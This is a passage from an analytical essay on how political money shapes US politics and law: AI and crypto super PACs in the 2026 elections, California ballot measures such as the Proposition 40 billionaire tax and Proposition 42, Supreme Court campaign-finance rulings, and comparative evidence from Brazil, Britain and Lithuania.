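| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
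| Alabama 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

The South Carolina figure includes money from a separate super PAC that supports data centers. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked Graham over this support, calling her "Data Center Darline".

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That fairly describes Leading the Future's results, but Public First lost races too, and the candidates who won benefited from the national swing. Leading the Future had said in the summer that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so its candidates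 will probably include many winners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How fear can move votes cheaply

An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, similarly told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support those who pushed for regulation.

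Chamon and Kaplan's model describes this kind of influence, in which a group gains from money it only threatens to spend. Suppose a senator thinks that voting against a crypto bill would create a 20 percent chance of a $20 million campaign against her, and that such a campaign would cut her chance of re-election by 5 percentage points. Voting no would lower her chance of re-election by one point on average (20 percent of 5). That is a small risk, but it could be enough to decide her vote if her voters don't care about crypto. If ten senators reason this way, the same $20 million has influenced ten votes.

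The threat is weaker if she stops believing that the campaign would hurt her. If Brown's victory convinces her that the campaign would cut her chance of re-election by only 1 point, then voting no lowers that chance by an average of only 0.2 points. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear, and that they now have much less reason to be afraid. An inflated win rate can keep up that fear among politicians who don't check which races were close.

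There is some sign that politicians respond to such threats. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that it would often be "easier to say nothing" about AI. But nobody knows how common such silence is.

The Senate's vote to block the Clarity Act also suggests that fear of crypto spending has a limited effect on legislators. The vote came seven weeks before Brown's victory, when his 2024 defeat was still the most prominent example of the industry's power and Fairshake had plenty of money left. Democrats had reasons to oppose the bill that outweighed the threat of this spending, and some could gain from defying the industry. Lang and Price report that several progressive candidates won Democratic primaries after attacking their opponents' ties to crypto. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia criticized AI super PACs during his campaign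 for the state senate and won.

Fairshake is continuing the strategy. The day after the election, Vetter warned that members of Congress "will have a choice: protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress". Crypto super PACs had about $90 million left to spend.

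## Can money write law directly through ballot initiatives?

Fairshake can threaten members of Congress with attack advertisements, but those members still decide how to vote. With a ballot initiative, a rich sponsor can bypass legislators by writing a law, paying to put it on the ballot and asking voters to pass it. Americans have used ballot measures to settle questions about women's suffrage, the minimum wage and limits on campaign contributions, according to the Center for Effective Government.

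### Buying a place on the ballot

In California, a sponsor files the text of a proposed law with the state and then has 180 days to collect signatures from registered voters. In 2026, an ordinary law needed about 547,000 valid signatures and a constitutional amendment about 875,000. A measure with enough signatures goes on the ballot even if legislators oppose it, and a simple majority of voters can pass it.

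Volunteers almost never collect enough signatures in time, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* Most sponsors hire firms that charge by the signature and raise their rates as the deadline approaches. Getting on the ballot typically costs several million dollars, not counting advertising.

Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American elections, calculates a campaign's cost per signature by dividing its spending on signature gathering by the number of signatures the state requires. At $8 per signature, for example, a constitutional amendment in California would cost $7 million to qualify. Few volunteer groups have that much, but a billionaire or a large company can easily afford it. California's reformers created the initiative in the early twentieth century to get around wealthy interests' power in the legislature,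 but using it now usually takes money.

A place on the ballot can be valuable even if voters never vote on the measure. In 2018, soda companies paid to gather signatures for a California initiative that would have made all local taxes harder to raise. They withdrew it after the legislature agreed to ban new local soda taxes through 2030. But a sponsor who wants to pass a law by initiative still has to persuade a majority of voters. New America's *The Economics of Direct Democracy* concludes that money is especially influential at the signature stage but does not reliably determine the result.

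### Does spending change the vote?

The traditional view is that money is better at blocking initiatives than at passing them. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber argued this in her 1999 book *The Populist Paradox*. According to Newswise (1999), she found that wealthy groups had been very successful at using initiatives to pressure politicians and to block other people's proposals, while citizen groups were much better at passing new laws.

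PPIC's *How Interest Groups Use the Initiative Process in California* gives her figures for 31 initiatives from 1988 to 1990. Economic groups, such as the insurance and tobacco industries, gave $99 million, 78 percent of it to defeat measures. Citizen groups gave $33 million, 88 percent of it to pass them. Only 22 percent of the initiatives that economic groups supported became law, compared with 60 percent of those that citizen groups supported. The rates also varied with who was on the other side:

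| Main supporters | Passed when citizen groups opposed | Passed when economic groups opposed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Citizen groups | 43% | 64% |
| Economic groups | 29% | 20% |

These figures are good evidence that economic groups struggled to pass laws, but weak evidence that their money blocked many. Measures that economic groups opposed failed 58 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those that citizen groups opposed, even though economic groups spent nearly 20 times as much on opposition. Economic groups may have fought the most popular measures, in which case their spending could have lost those measures many votes without defeating them. With only 31 initiatives, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

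*The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (Stratmann, 2005) reports that this kind of research had led to the view that money spent to pass an initiative does little and that only opposition money might matter. But as in candidate races, campaigns often spend the most on measures in danger of losing, which can make effective advertising look useless.

To get around this problem, Stratmann (2006), in *Is spending more potent for or against a proposition?*, studied television advertising for and against California measures from 2000 to 2004. He compared support for the same measure in places that saw different amounts of advertising, so the measure's overall popularity could not explain the differences. He found that advertising by both sides had a substantial effect, and that supporters' advertising worked at least as well as opponents'. De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011),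 in *Financing Direct Democracy*, reached a similar conclusion using an instrumental variable for spending on California initiatives from 1976 to 2004. In a 2008 field experiment covering about 18 percent of Oregon's households, a campaign also won votes both for and against initiatives.

In a newer preliminary draft, *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps*, Aspuru and Navarro (2023) studied 50 heavily advertised measures from 2010 to 2020. They estimated that a campaign gained about 0.8 to 1.1 points of margin in a television market when it ran 1,000 more advertisements there than its opponents. That isn't much more than similar research found for House races, which is surprising because voters on ballot measures have no party label to follow.

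Suppose an advertisement costs $1,000 to run, and a campaign runs 1,000 more advertisements than its opponents in each of a dozen California markets. It would spend an extra $12 million to improve its margin by about one point. Actual prices vary widely, and Aspuru and Navarro assume that every advertisement works equally well, which is unlikely once voters are tired of a campaign.

WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass* reports a stronger relationship across 448 measures from 2010 to 2024. Each extra $1 million spent against a measure was associated with a drop of 8 to 10 percent in its odds of passing. At that rate, a measure with an even chance of passing would have about a 28 percent chance if opponents spent $10 million more. But this pattern can't hold for very large sums. A 2026 measure that faced $378 million in opposition came within 3 points of passing, though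 the pattern would have made a heavy loss all but certain.

### One company-written law that passed and two betting measures that failed

In 2019, California passed a law that would have required companies such as Uber and Lyft to treat many of their drivers as employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app-based employers responded by writing Proposition 22, which let them keep drivers as independent contractors in return for some guaranteed pay and benefits. Its supporters raised about $205 million, roughly ten times as much as its opponents, who were mainly labor unions. It passed in November 2020 with 58.6 percent of the vote. Under its terms, the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it.

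The companies had lost in the legislature and then got the law they wanted from voters, but it is less clear that advertising won it for them. By Aspuru and Navarro's estimates, a 17-point margin would require an advantage of at least 15,000 advertisements in every market, far more than most of the differences they studied. The companies could also reach drivers and passengers through their own apps, which spending totals don't fully capture, and many voters probably wanted to keep a service they used.

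The sports-betting contest of 2022 was even more expensive and produced no new law. Proposition 26, backed by Native American tribes, would have allowed sports betting in person at tribal casinos and racetracks. Proposition 27, backed by FanDuel, DraftKings and other companies, would have allowed it online. The campaigns for and against the two measures raised about $460 million, about two-fifths of the $1.10 billion that Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure campaign finance, 2022* counted for 140 measures nationwide. Proposition 26 won 33 percent of the vote and Proposition 27 less than 18 percent.

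Both betting measures had rich opponents as well as rich supporters, the combination with the lowest success rate in Gerber's data. The companies behind Proposition 22 faced no rival industry. Most initiatives attract much less money than any of these. Ballotpedia's *State ballot measure campaign finance analyses* puts the 2023 average at $4.6 million per measure, or about $1.7 million without three expensive ones in Ohio. A very large spender could therefore outspend everyone else on a typical measure, until a rival with as much at stake joined in.

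### The billionaire tax of 2026

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West proposed it to replace federal healthcare funding that the state was about to lose. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion. Ten percent of the revenue would have gone to education and food assistance, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

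Very wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat Proposition 40, California's proposed wealth tax on billionaires, while the campaign for it raised $33.5 million (The Santa Clara, *California Voters Reject Prop. 40 Billionaire Tax*, 2026). The Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave $102 million to Building a Better California, the committee he founded to oppose the tax. Voters rejected the measure by 52.8 to 47.2 percent (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026).

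Although large for political spending, these sums were small compared with the tax. Someone worth $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, so giving $102 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of having to pay the tax by about 2 percentage points. Free riding is also less of a problem when a few people each have billions at stake.

Besides advertising against the tax, the opponents funded several rival initiatives, and two of them, Propositions 41 and 42, reached the ballot. Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property, including investments, business interests, intellectual property and retirement accounts, but not real estate. It also bans retroactive state taxes except in a declared emergency. If voters had approved both Propositions 40 and 42, the one with more yes votes would generally have prevailed, according to The Jerusalem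 Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*.

This gave the billionaires a second way to stop the tax. Proposition 42 won 51.3 percent of the vote. If Proposition 40 had also passed but with fewer votes, such as 50.5 percent, it would probably still not have taken effect.

Kiernan (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* that the rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures early in the year. Competing petitions can have this effect because they need the same paid workers, which drives up the price of each signature. The union then had little left to answer a barrage of advertisements, text messages and mailers claiming that Proposition 40, which applied only to billionaires, was a step toward taxing ordinary Californians' retirement accounts.

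### Did the money defeat the tax?

Proposition 40 had a narrow lead two months before the election, but its support then fell by 6 points, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026). The measure finished 2.8 points short of half the vote, so the opposition's spending changed the result if it caused about half of that fall. This is plausible because, on Aspuru and Navarro's estimates, an advantage of about 5,000 to 7,000 advertisements in each market would be enough to produce the whole 5.6-point margin of defeat.

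But the tax also had opponents who weren't billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, came out against it early and tried to negotiate it off the ballot. He argued that a one-time tax would not fix the state's finances and would drive away wealthy residents, whose income tax the state relies on heavily. Planned Parenthood and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed it, although the California Democratic Party supported it. Thad Kousser, who co-wrote the 2011 study of initiative spending, called it "an unforced error" to give almost all the money to healthcare, because other services would lose funding if billionaires left.

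Californians also have a long record of voting against taxes. Christopher (2026), in *5 tax measures are on the California ballot*, found that they tend to reject new ones, and Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the results on Propositions 40 and 42 as part of that trend. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same voters approved Proposition 3, which made a tax on high earners permanent. But Proposition 3 continued an existing tax, while no state had ever taxed billionaires' wealth.

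About seven in ten voters aged 65 and over opposed Proposition 40, while most voters under 30 supported it. The campaign's ads warning about retirement accounts may have persuaded older voters, who had the most reason to worry about those accounts. But older voters may also have been more skeptical of the tax from the start.

The shortfall was small enough that either the money or the split among Democrats could have decided the result. Billionaires also funded Proposition 41, a tax transparency measure on the same ballot, but it lost, so money alone did not guarantee success.

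### A rule that protects wealth in future

Proposition 42 matters more in the long run than the tax's defeat. Its supporters spent $159 million, most of it from billionaires (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Much of this seems to be part of the $378 million, so the two sums shouldn't be added. With about 96 percent of votes counted, the proposition led by only 2.6 points, so a better-funded opposition campaign might have stopped it.

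If the billionaires had done no more than defeat Proposition 40, legislators could have written a different wealth tax the next year. Many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the rich to pay more but disliked the design of the union's tax. As Yu and colleagues point out, Proposition 42 now prevents them from considering another version. Wealthy people used their money to pass a rule that will protect their wealth from later majorities unless voters amend the constitution again.

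Baumgartner suggested that existing law may already favor those who had the most money in earlier fights, but tracing a law back to the money behind it is usually hard. For Proposition 42, the sums and the main donors are on record. If few people campaign for a wealth tax in California in future because of the measure, billionaires may keep their advantage while spending very little.

On this one question, the donors came close to controlling the law. They funded a constitutional rule and got it passed over organized opposition, without needing the legislature. But they needed a majority of voters, and they won it partly by offering to protect ordinary people's savings as well as their own. Police and firefighter unions promoted the measure as a defense of pensions.

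Propositions 22 and 42 also suggest revising Gerber's conclusion that money is more effective at blocking measures than at passing them. Both were new laws, but they protected existing arrangements. App companies already treated their drivers as contractors, and California did not tax billionaires' investments. The betting measures, which would have introduced something new, failed. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that rich sponsors do better when they ask voters to keep things as they are, even if that requires a yes vote.

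The healthcare union plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to fund healthcare. A new tax on billionaires' assets would now have to overcome the constitutional ban as well as the billionaires' advertising.

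## Can money change the rules that govern political money?

Proposition 42 protects California's billionaires from one kind of tax. A rule that protected political spending itself could be worth more to donors, because it would help them in later fights on any subject. The feedback worry is that money can loosen the limits on political money, and that each loosening makes the next one cheaper:

cost of the nth change = C × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

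Here C is the cost of the first change and r is the share by which each success lowers the cost of the next. Suppose the first change costs $100 million. Without feedback (r = 0), ten changes cost $1 billion. If each success lowers the next cost by 20 percent, ten changes cost about $446 million, and the total never passes $500 million no matter how many changes follow. If each success angers opponents and raises the next cost by 20 percent, ten changes cost about $2.6 billion.

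Many limits on political money have been removed since 1976. But the worry about money changing these rules is justified only if money led to the removals and each removal made the next one cheaper to achieve.

### Fifty years of rulings

| Ruling | Limit that fell | Who brought the case |
|---|---|---|
| Buckley v. Valeo (1976) | Caps on spending by candidates and independent spenders | Senator James Buckley, the rich liberal donor Stewart Mott and others from left and right |
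| Citizens United v. FEC (2010) | Ban on independent expenditures by companies and unions | A conservative nonprofit, funded mostly by individuals |
| SpeechNow.org v. FEC (2010, appeals court) | Caps on gifts to groups that only make independent expenditures | A new political group and its would-be donors |
| McCutcheon v. FEC (2014) | Cap on one person's total giving to candidates, parties and PACs | Shaun McCutcheon, an Alabama businessman, and the Republican National Committee |
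| FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate (2022) | $250,000 cap on repaying a candidate's loans from donations made after the election | Senator Ted Cruz and his campaign |
| NRSC v. FEC (2026) | Caps on party spending coordinated with candidates | Two Republican party committees, J.D. Vance and Representative Steve Chabot |

The reasoning began in Buckley, where the justices treated spending on politics as speech. They struck down limits on spending but upheld limits on contributions because a large gift to a candidate could be part of a corrupt deal. The Court now allows limits on political money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (money in exchange for official action) or its appearance.

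In Citizens United, the majority held that independent spending carries too little risk that money will be traded for political favors to justify a limit. Within three months, a federal appeals court extended that logic in SpeechNow, reasoning that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither does a gift to a group that does the spending. That decision created the super PAC, and the Supreme Court has never reviewed it, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025).

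McCutcheon removed the limit on how much one person could give to all federal candidates combined. Before the 2014 decision, that limit was $48,600 over two years, so a donor could not legally give the maximum to a candidate in every House district. Cruz created his own test case by lending his campaign $260,000 the day before the 2018 election, $10,000 more than it could legally repay from donations made after the election.

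In NRSC, the justices overruled a 2001 decision that had rested on two arguments. The first was that party money could give donors undue influence over officeholders. According to the Federal Election Commission, the majority replied that the Court no longer accepts undue influence as a reason for limits. The second argument was that donors could use parties to get around the caps on gifts to candidates. The majority thought the remaining rules already prevented this, because a gift to a party counts toward the candidate's cap if the donor directs it to that candidate, and parties must disclose their donors.

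Martin and Totenberg (2026) note in *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* that the Court had cited protections like these party limits in earlier cases as a reason it could safely remove other rules. The Court can repeat this reasoning, justifying each ruling by pointing to limits that it may remove in a later one.

### Who paid for the lawsuits

The evidence on who paid for the cases is incomplete, but donors clearly supported some of them. Two donor-funded nonprofits, the Institute for Justice and the Center for Competitive Politics, supplied the lawyers in SpeechNow. The Center, now called the Institute for Free Speech, also represents the groups suing to overturn Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs. An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer helped argue Buckley. Party committees, which also get their money from donors, were among the plaintiffs in McCutcheon and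 NRSC.

In 2014, Congress made a change that comes close to the feared feedback loop, in which political money helps loosen the rules that limit it. Near the end of a 1,603-page spending bill, leaders of both parties added a clause that created special accounts for the parties. The clause raised the most that one person could give to the Republican or Democratic National Committee from $32,400 a year to $324,000. Parties can use one of these accounts for court cases, so the looser limit made it easier to pay for lawsuits against other limits. The clause also fits the view that money has the most influence when few people are watching, though here the politicians who wrote the rule were the ones who would receive the money.

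Still, lawsuits cost little compared with other political spending, and since Buckley no federal cap has limited what rich people may spend on their own. Later cases became easier to win mainly because of precedent. The lawyers in SpeechNow, for example, could rely on Citizens United at no cost to them.

### Where a favor becomes a crime

The Court has also narrowed corruption law. Virginia governor Bob McDonnell and his wife accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from the head of a dietary supplement company. McDonnell arranged meetings for the businessman and hosted an event for the company's product. In 2016, the justices unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction. They held that setting up a meeting or calling another official is not by itself an "official act" under federal bribery law. The official must make a decision on a specific matter, press or advise someone else to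 make one, or agree to do so.

James Snyder, a mayor in Indiana, took $13,000 from a truck company after the city bought about $1.1 million worth of trucks from it. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the federal law used to convict him covers bribes, which an official agrees to before acting, but not rewards given afterward without a prior agreement. State and local laws may still forbid such rewards, and a separate statute forbids them for federal officials.

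McDonnell matters more for political money, because access is what donors most reliably get. A donor who pays for a hearing and gets only a hearing is now fairly safe from federal bribery charges. But prosecuted politicians, not donors, brought both cases, and the liberal justices joined the ruling for McDonnell. Many of them worried that a broad law would let prosecutors charge any official who took a contribution and then helped a constituent.

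### Did money or legal belief decide these cases?

The argument that money can change these rules starts with who sits on the Supreme Court. The Court upheld the limit on party spending by 5–4 in 2001 and struck it down by 6–3 in 2026, after all five justices in the earlier majority had left. In 2003, Sandra Day O'Connor cast a deciding vote to uphold limits on corporate election advertising. Samuel Alito replaced her in 2006, and his vote helped overturn those limits in Citizens United. Anyone who can influence appointments can therefore influence the rules on political money, and rich donors have paid to do so.

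The largest known gift came from Barre Seid, a Chicago manufacturer. He gave his company to a trust run by Leonard Leo, a conservative lawyer who had advised Donald Trump on which judges to appoint, and the company's sale in 2021 brought the trust about $1.6 billion. The Court already had its six conservative justices by then, so this money can't explain their appointments. It could affect later ones, although the trust also funds causes unrelated to courts.

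Earlier spending is more relevant. The Judicial Crisis Network, a group close to Leo that does not name its donors, said it spent $7 million to keep Merrick Garland off the Court in 2016 and planned to spend $10 million to get Neil Gorsuch onto it in 2017. Liberal groups also ran campaigns. Senators voted mostly by party on these nominees, so advertising probably changed few votes. Leo's advice may have mattered more, since Trump chose from lists Leo had helped write. Leo gained that influence through decades of work in the Federalist Society, a donor-funded network of conservative lawyers, and a newcomer could not quickly buy it.

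Legal belief may explain these rulings, because judges held these views long before the money arrived. In Buckley, only one of the eight justices taking part would have upheld the cap on independent spending. Anthony Kennedy, who wrote Citizens United, had argued for the same result in a 1990 dissent. The ACLU, which is not usually seen as serving corporate donors, supported the challenge in Citizens United. Federal judges also serve for life and don't need contributions. The Court upheld disclosure rules 8–1 in Citizens United, although many large donors would have preferred secrecy.

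Money and belief can work together here, so treating them as competing explanations seems wrong to me. Judges' beliefs explain their votes well, while money may help explain why people with those beliefs became judges. Lobbyists similarly help legislators who already agree with them. But Republican presidents had many reasons to want conservative judges, including abortion and gun rights, and would probably have appointed similar people even if no donor had cared about campaign finance.

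The link between money and judges is more direct in states that elect them. In 2004, Don Blankenship, the head of the coal company Massey, spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on West Virginia's highest court while Massey was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict. Benjamin later joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that he should have stepped aside, so Benjamin's vote did not settle the case. Large sums do not always win the seat either, as Musk found in Wisconsin.

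### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

Voters can approve tighter limits on political money, which is some evidence that wealthy donors do not control the rules, but courts can block those limits. In November 2024, about 75 percent of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 annual cap on what any person or organization may give to a super PAC for independent expenditures in state and local races. Two Maine PACs sued the next month, and in July 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked the cap.

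*Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, follows the same logic as *SpeechNow*. A gift to a super PAC is one step further from the candidate than the super PAC's own spending. The judge reasoned that if the spending poses too little risk of corruption to justify a limit, the gift must pose even less. She also found that every court to consider the question seemed to have reached the same answer.

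The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose organization joined the case to defend the cap, thinks this is a mistake. In *If not now, when?*, Lessig (2026) argues that Citizens United depended on a rule against coordination between the candidate and the spender, but no such rule separates the candidate from the donor. Suppose a governor offers a developer a permit if he gives $1 million to the super PAC supporting her. The super PAC might then buy advertisements without ever speaking to her, so its spending would be independent even though the gift was a bribe.

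Lessig is right that the spender's independence doesn't make the donor independent. The developer's bargain is already a crime, and a cap would also block many honest gifts, but the same objections apply to caps on gifts to candidates, which the Court upheld in Buckley. Lessig goes too far, however, when he says the judge acknowledged that these gifts do corrupt. She accepted that possibility only for the sake of argument, and decided that Citizens United left her no choice.

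A federal appeals court in Boston heard the appeal on July 29, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief against Maine's cap (*Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*, 2025). A ruling for Maine would break with other appeals courts and make the Supreme Court more likely to finally review SpeechNow.

### Montana's attempt to avoid Citizens United

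Montana's Initiative 194 instead relies on the state's authority over companies, which exist because state law creates them and gives them powers such as owning property and signing contracts. The initiative defines companies, unions, nonprofits and similar bodies as "artificial persons" and does not give them the power to spend money on elections. A mining company, for example, would then have no power to buy campaign advertisements. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose work helped inspire the measure, argues that no court has said a state must grant companies this power (The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026)).

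Registered political committees and news organizations are exempt, according to Furshong (2026) in *Montanans push back against corporate money*. Individuals can spend as before. The Montana Republican Party complains in *MTGOP Passes Resolution Formally Opposing Initiative 194* (2026) that this favors billionaires from other states over local family businesses. The criticism is fair if the aim is to limit the very rich, because Musk could still spend his own money in Montana, and the owner of a private company could pay herself a dividend and spend that. The measure would do more to restrict public companies, unions and nonprofits that hide their donors.

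Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, rejected the original proposal, a constitutional amendment, and the state's supreme court agreed with him. The sponsors then rewrote it as an ordinary law, which won nearly 66 percent of the vote on November 3, 2026, with more than 307,000 in favor (XL Country's *Should Montana's Attorney General Defend Laws Voters Approve?* (2026)).

Opponents, including the Montana Republican Party's central committee and several conservative nonprofits, sued in federal court that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. They say the law violates their rights to free speech and association and is too vague to follow. The party also says it relies on corporate contributions to pay for its independent expenditures.

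Citizens United is a serious obstacle to Moore's theory, because the majority rejected the idea that a state may make companies give up free speech in return for the advantages it grants them. Moore can answer that Montana is only declining to grant a power, not taking away a right. But judges may see little difference if a company still can't speak about elections. In 2012, the Supreme Court also overturned, without hearing argument, a Montana court's decision to uphold the state's century-old limits on corporate spending.

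Knudsen says the new law violates the First Amendment and will not defend it, but he will enforce it when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it first. *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the sponsors have asked to defend it themselves. Early reports named William Mercer, a Trump appointee, as the judge. *Citizens United and the judge hearing Mont. ban on corporate political money* (O'Brien, 2026), a later report, names Brian Morris, who sat on the Montana court that the Supreme Court overruled in 2012.

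Hawaii's legislature passed a law like Montana's in May 2026, and opponents have challenged that one in court too. Campaign finance measures were on the ballot in four states in November, including Michigan (TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026)).

### How far the feedback has run

The remaining limits are the caps on gifts to candidates and parties, the ban on direct corporate contributions to federal candidates, and most disclosure rules. Independent spending has no cap. Lessig cites a New York Times calculation that billionaires' share of outside spending rose from 0.3 percent around the time of Citizens United to 19 percent in 2024.

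We lack good evidence that this extra money bought the later rulings. To do that, the money would have had to elect presidents and senators who then appointed different judges, and money has a modest effect on such elections. The Republicans had more cash than the Democrats when the Court decided NRSC, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Big win!’ US Supreme Court again rejects cap on political campaign spending* (2026), but they lost the Senate four months later, so Democrats will be able to block Trump's judicial nominees from January.

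Public opinion is another check, and it is cheap to use. Jeff Mangan, who founded the Montana campaign, said in 2025 that $500,000 would be a small price for undoing Citizens United. That is a tiny fraction of what billionaires spent on Proposition 42. But opponents who lose the vote can still defeat the limit in court. If the Supreme Court rules that the Constitution forbids a limit, only a later Court or a constitutional amendment can restore it.

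The donors' gains have been durable, even if each one did little to bring about the next. Someone who wanted to protect political spending for decades would get more from one favorable precedent than from winning most elections. But he would need a majority of judges who already agreed with him, and there is little evidence that he could create one with money alone.

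## How institutions change what money can buy

Donors fight over the rules on political money because they expect the rules to affect what money can buy. Researchers can test this expectation by studying places where the rules changed. A new cap or ban should change how much political power money buys if the rules matter, but make little difference if donors can always find another way to spend it.

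### Spending caps in Brazil and Britain

In 2015, during a major corruption scandal, Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations and its Congress capped campaign spending. Candidates for mayor could spend up to R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70 percent of the most that any candidate in the town had spent in 2012, whichever was higher. The law then adjusted the two amounts for inflation over different periods, which created a jump in the caps. In 2016, candidates could spend R$108,039 in towns where the biggest spender in 2012 had spent just under R$142,857, and about R$133,700 in towns where the biggest spender had spent just over that amount. Nobody in 2012 could have known about this rule, so towns just above and just below the line should otherwise be alike.

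Avis, Ferraz and colleagues compared these towns in *Money and Politics* (2017). Eligible mayors won re-election 34 percent of the time under the looser cap and 23 percent under the stricter one. Races under the looser cap had about 9 percent fewer candidates, and the average candidate was about 40 percent wealthier. Mayors spent about R$10,000 more, while their challengers' combined spending barely rose. About three-quarters of the extra money candidates raised was their own.

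The stricter caps therefore helped challengers and less wealthy candidates and hurt sitting mayors and the rich. This is evidence against the argument, often made by critics of caps, that they protect incumbents, who are already well known. Candidates under the stricter cap used Facebook more, so some campaigning did move online. Avis and colleagues found no sign that parties or gifts in kind made up the difference, though well-hidden spending would be hard to detect.

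Brazil's ban on corporate donations may have had the opposite effect, making candidates' personal wealth more useful. The ban applied everywhere, so comparing towns can't isolate its effect, but candidates' own money rose from 25 percent of campaign funds in 2012 to 40 percent in 2016. Brazilians could give at most 10 percent of their annual income to other people's campaigns, while candidates could fund themselves up to the spending cap.

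The caps also had more effect on who won elections than on what government did. In the published version of the study, Avis and colleagues (2022) found no significant short-run improvement in outcomes such as education and health.

Britain has capped candidates' spending since 1883, when Parliament responded to a notoriously corrupt and expensive election. The cap is a fixed amount plus a sum for each voter, with a higher allowance for rural "county" seats. These amounts changed twelve times between 1885 and 2010, and some reforms affected county seats more than urban ones. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies 2016) compares how the two kinds of seat changed afterward.

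He estimated that raising the cap by £100,000 in 2018 prices made the average campaign £43,000 more expensive and reduced the number of candidates by 0.3. It also raised incumbents' share of money and votes by about 10 to 15 percentage points. These effects look large because a £100,000 increase is more than twice the average cap of £38,000. A £10,000 increase would imply about one-tenth of each effect.

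Richer candidates seem to have gained from looser spending caps in Britain too, although the evidence is cruder than in Brazil. Fouirnaies had no data on wealth, so he used titles or honors, which about 1 percent of candidates had, as a proxy. Differences between the parties also suggest that richer candidates gained. For each extra pound the cap allowed, Conservative and Liberal candidates spent about 70 pence more, compared with 30 pence for Labour candidates.

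Spending caps matter less if few candidates reach them. CEPR reports that British candidates spent 75 percent of the legal maximum on average from 1885 to 1911, but only a third of it in recent elections. Tightening the caps slightly today would probably change little.

### Donations and public contracts

In 2006, before Brazil banned corporate donations, companies provided 55 percent of the funds raised by candidates for the lower house of Congress. In *The Spoils of Victory*, Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson (2014) compared candidates who barely won that year with those who barely lost. When a candidate from the ruling Workers' Party won, each public-works company that had donated to the campaign received an extra $74,000 to $185,000 in government contracts, or 14 to 39 times the average donation. Donors to other parties' candidates had no detectable gain, even when those parties were allied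 with the government.

A contract is worth much less to a company than its face value. If the company keeps 10 percent of the contract as profit, contracts worth 14 times its donation would earn it 1.4 times the donation. It also has to cover its donations to candidates who lose. If it gives $10,000 to each of two candidates and only one wins, it earns $14,000 at the low estimate, which is less than the $20,000 it donated. At the high estimate, it earns $39,000.

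Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch studied close American elections and found no detectable effect on donors' share prices, but gains as small as these would not show up in those prices. The two studies alone can't show that American politicians sell fewer favors than Brazilian ones.

Lithuania is a better test because the rule changed while the companies stayed the same. It banned corporate donations from January 1, 2012 and replaced much of the money with public funding. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2017) covers 250,000 government contracts from 2008 to 2013. Before the ban, companies that donated won more often than other bidders. Afterward, their chance of winning fell by five percentage points relative to companies that had never donated, and their advantage disappeared.

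The two groups' success rates had moved in parallel for 40 months before the ban, so donors' success was probably not already declining. Most contracts went to the lowest sealed bid, and officials closely monitored the process, which should have left little room for favors. Baltrunaite thinks that officials leaked information about rival bids. If a donor willing to build a school for €800,000 learns that its only rival has bid €1 million, it can bid €990,000 and still win. Consistent with this explanation, donors lost their advantage only in tenders with several bidders, and before the ban they had more often won by a narrow margin.

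The leaks would have been expensive. Government purchases were about 14 percent of Lithuania's national output, companies that had donated won 29 percent of the contracts, and their prices fell by an estimated 24 percent after the ban:

14% × 29% × 24% ≈ 1% of national output

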